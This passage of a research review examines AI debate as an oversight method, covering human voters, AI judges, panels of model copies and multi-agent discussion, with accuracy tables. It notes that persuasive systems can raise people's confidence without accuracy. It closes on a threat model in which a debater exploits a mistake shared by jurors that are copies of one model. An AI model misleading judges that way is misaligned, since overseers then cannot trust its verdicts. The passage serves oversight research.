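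Most of that gain came from the debate, because the gain is measured from votes cast before the debate to votes cast after it. The effect of voting is clearer from a comparison with individuals who had read the debates. Their accuracy was 61.3%, in a pool that overlaps with these voters but may not match them exactly, so an average individual would have got about 44 of the 72 cases right. The simple majority got 45 right and the weighted vote 47. Three independent judges of the same accuracy would reach a correct majority in about 48 cases (67%). Low accuracy before the debate also makes voting look better than it was, since a majority of people who are usually wrong does worse than its average member.

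The members' initial beliefs mattered far more than the voting rule. After the debate, the simple majority was right in 83% of groups where most members had started with a true broader belief, and in 42% where most had started with a false one.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense if confident people are more often right, and here they were. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate were right 74% of the time. However, consultancy raised confidence without improving accuracy, so a persuasive system could mislead people and also give their votes more weight.

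Two to four people met in a chat room for each discussion, which lasted three to ten minutes, and a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Six people changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and seven changed from right to wrong. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but the group did no better than its average member had done before the discussion.

This result fits the earlier experiments. All the members had read the same debate, so they had little evidence to pool, unlike groups with a hidden profile. They also had no way to prove to each other how many quantum computers a consulting firm expects to exist by 2030. Groups working on the card task share all their evidence too, but a member who solves it can prove the answer to the others.

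### AI models judging alone

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

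Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The study's title claims that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. This claim is about how accuracy changed. Every model except Gemma was still more accurate after the debate than the people in the debate condition, who were right 57.6% of the time. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left the stronger models little room to improve.

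The small models' losses came largely from the order in which they read the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68% and 27%. A vote among three copies of Gemma would not remove this error, since all three would favour whichever argument came first. Giving half the judges on a panel the opposite order would at least keep their errors from all favouring the same side.

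To create AI judges with false beliefs, the researchers told a model in its instructions that it held a particular broader belief. Among judges given false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to compare with those for people. The instructions told the model to respond from the assigned point of view, but also to revise its belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction.

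### Panels of AI judges

The AI panels had three or seven members. Judges assigned a true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels, and judges assigned a false belief had it in the rest. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels drew on the five larger models, and each judge had an invented persona with details such as a religion and a political affiliation. After the debate, the judges exchanged their main points, replied to one another and gave a final verdict.

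| Panel | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges, free to disagree | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, free to disagree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

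The top row counts panel decisions, using a simple majority for the two earlier stages. The other rows count individual verdicts. Panels of copies that voted without talking were right 53.8% of the time with three members and 56.3% with seven. Neither result was significantly better than the vote before the debate.

Carro and colleagues conclude that adding judges does not improve accuracy, but their design left larger panels little chance to do better. In the jury theorem, a larger panel is more accurate because it is less likely to have a mistaken majority. In this experiment, half the panels of each size had a mistaken majority. If every judge kept the assigned belief, panels of any size would be right half the time.

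Requiring agreement lowered accuracy by five percentage points, or 19 of the 386 panels. But about 16 panels failed to agree, and the researchers counted those as wrong, so much of the drop may come from panels that gave no answer rather than a wrong one. A developer might prefer no answer, because it at least shows that the question needs more attention. About 200 panels, or 52%, unanimously chose the wrong answer, though this rate partly reflects how many panels began with a mistaken majority.

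On panels of three copies, 25% of minority judges changed their verdict during the discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. People voting on yes-or-no questions also tend to move towards the majority. If majorities are wrong as often as they are right, this movement makes a panel more unanimous but no more accurate on average.

Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may even be more persuasive than true ones. On panels of three copies, 26% of minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer, while 18% of those with a false belief switched to it. The judges with true beliefs had also been more confident. However, the difference in switching rates was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

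On mixed panels of seven, the pattern was reversed. Only 11% of minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer, while 28% of those with a false belief switched to the right answer. This difference helps explain the study's one clear gain from discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the same judges had started at 61.3% before the debate, so half of that gain only made up for a drop during the debate.

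It is also unclear what made the mixed panels better. Their members differed in both model and persona, but they may also have been more capable. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used on the uniform panels, was less accurate after a debate than each of the other four models when none had an assigned belief. The researchers also did not test voting on mixed panels, so we don't know whether the judges would have done as well by voting without discussion.

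### Why talking might leave beliefs where they were

In multi-agent debate, which many developers use, several LLMs answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. No model has to defend a side, so this is deliberation rather than AI debate in the sense used so far. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that most of its benefit comes from the vote.

In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each reply that gave that answer, including its own.

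Suppose the right answer has weight a out of a total of s, so that the agent's belief in it is p = a/s. If n agents reply and each is right with probability p, then on average np replies are right. The expected new belief is

(a + np)/(s + n) = (sp + np)/(s + n) = p,

which is the same as the old one. For example, suppose five agents each give the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong answers a total weight of 2. Their belief in the right answer is 60%. If four of them happen to answer correctly, it rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, it stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

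The proof requires that each agent listen to agents who, on average, have the same belief as it does. This holds if identical agents all read one another's replies. If the agents differ, a weak one can learn from a strong one, but the strong one does worse by listening to the weak one. The group's overall belief still doesn't change on average if all the agents hear one another and start with equal total weight.

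The theorem concerns beliefs, and the accuracy of a vote can still change. In the example, a majority vote of the five agents is right 68% of the time without discussion and 67% of the time after one exchange, because the agents have all updated on the same replies and now tend to be wrong at the same time.

The theorem's key assumption is that every reply adds the same weight, whatever argument comes with it, so the theorem cannot show that arguments are useless. The assumption fails if right answers come with better arguments. If a right reply adds 2 to the weight of its answer and a wrong reply adds 1, the expected belief in the right answer in the same example rises from 60% to 68% after one exchange. In the reasoning puzzles used by Trouche and colleagues, sound arguments did carry more weight than unsound ones.

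Experiments can test whether LLMs respond to better arguments. Choi and colleagues gave five copies of a small model seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine.

| Average over seven sets | One agent | Vote without discussion | Vote after the best form of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 72% | 70% |

Discussion lowered accuracy most when Qwen agents did arithmetic. A vote without discussion was right 99% of the time, but a vote after two rounds in which every agent read all the replies was right only 76%. On medical questions, discussion did slightly better than voting alone, at 81% or 82% against 79%. With three GPT-4 agents, the accuracy of the two methods differed by at most two percentage points on four of the sets.

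The theorem only partly explains these results. As predicted, the average agent's accuracy stayed fairly level from round to round on most sets, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The measurements start with the first round of discussion, when Qwen's average on arithmetic was 54%, compared with 81% for an agent working alone. The largest change therefore seems to have been a loss of accuracy before the first measurement, which the theorem does not predict.

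Choi and colleagues also tried to steer discussion towards correct answers. When they had agents keep any right answer they gave, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This requires knowing the answers, so it shows only what discussion could achieve if agents never abandoned a right one. A practical version, in which agents keep answers that match the previous round's majority, raised Qwen's average to 76%, still just below that of voting without discussion.

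Some of the earlier evidence for discussion may come from how researchers extracted the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier study's extraction method, discussion beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. When they instead told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

### Jurors that make the same mistakes

Voting helped Qwen with arithmetic because its copies made different mistakes, but copies of a model that judge other systems' work may all make the same one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports error correlations for juries made by sampling one model several times. When the juries chose the better of two responses, the correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the earlier formula, five judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to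 about 1.04 independent judges, and five with a correlation of 0.69 to about 1.3.

The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. The researchers predicted such results to within two percentage points for every such jury, using a statistical model in which some questions are harder than others for every juror, and jurors err independently once the difficulty is fixed. Agreement among copies is very weak evidence that they are right. With a correlation of 0.95, the statistical model implies that five copies of the smallest Qwen3 would all be wrong on about 51% of the questions, compared with only 4% for five independent judges of the same accuracy.

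In another test, pairs of different models exchanged rebuttals before giving a verdict. Qwen3-4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1 were right 89.7% of the time, 24 points more than in the first round. But GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time, so the pair did no better than its stronger member. Part of the gain may also be an artefact, because the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first response and did not record how often this happened.

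*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested sixteen small models on deciding whether solutions to problems were correct. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, and juries of three, chosen from the five best models, improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. When three judges criticised one another's verdicts over several rounds, accuracy fell in every set-up tested. However, the judges were given the correct answer, so the test was closer to marking an exam than to judging a debate without a supplied answer, and they had little to learn from one another.

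Discussion helped some AI models far more in the hidden-profile tests by Li and colleagues, where each agent had facts that the others needed. On the panels described here, every juror read the same material, so discussion could help only by improving the jurors' reasoning. Discussion clearly helped only the mixed panels of seven. Carro and colleagues, *When the Judge Changes* and Laddha and colleagues describe no panel known to have outperformed its best member through discussion.

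### Which findings about people recur

Several findings about human groups also hold for AI panels. Voting helps less when members make the same errors, minorities tend to give way to majorities, and groups whose members hold different evidence focus too much on the facts they all share. Copies of one model may be an extreme case of shared error, because they have the same training as well as the same evidence.

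People grew more confident after the debate and again after the discussion, while the Claude judges with assigned beliefs became less confident after the debate and regained only some of that confidence after the discussion. These judges were also more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were right. Weighting votes by confidence is therefore less useful with such judges than with people.

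Other findings about group deliberation have not been tested on panels that judge AI debates. The judges in these studies gave their views at the same time, so a cascade could not develop in the usual way. Debate pushed most groups of AI judges towards their assigned beliefs, but this happened before the judges talked to one another, so it was not group polarisation. None of the studies gave panel members different parts of the evidence about a debate, which is the situation where discussion can help most.

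The most important gap in the evidence is about debaters that try to exploit the panel. The debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues argued for assigned statements, did not know the judges' beliefs and were not trained against these judges. The theoretical case for juries is about a debater that searches for a mistake most jurors share. If the jurors are copies of one model, with error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, such a debater may find one quickly.
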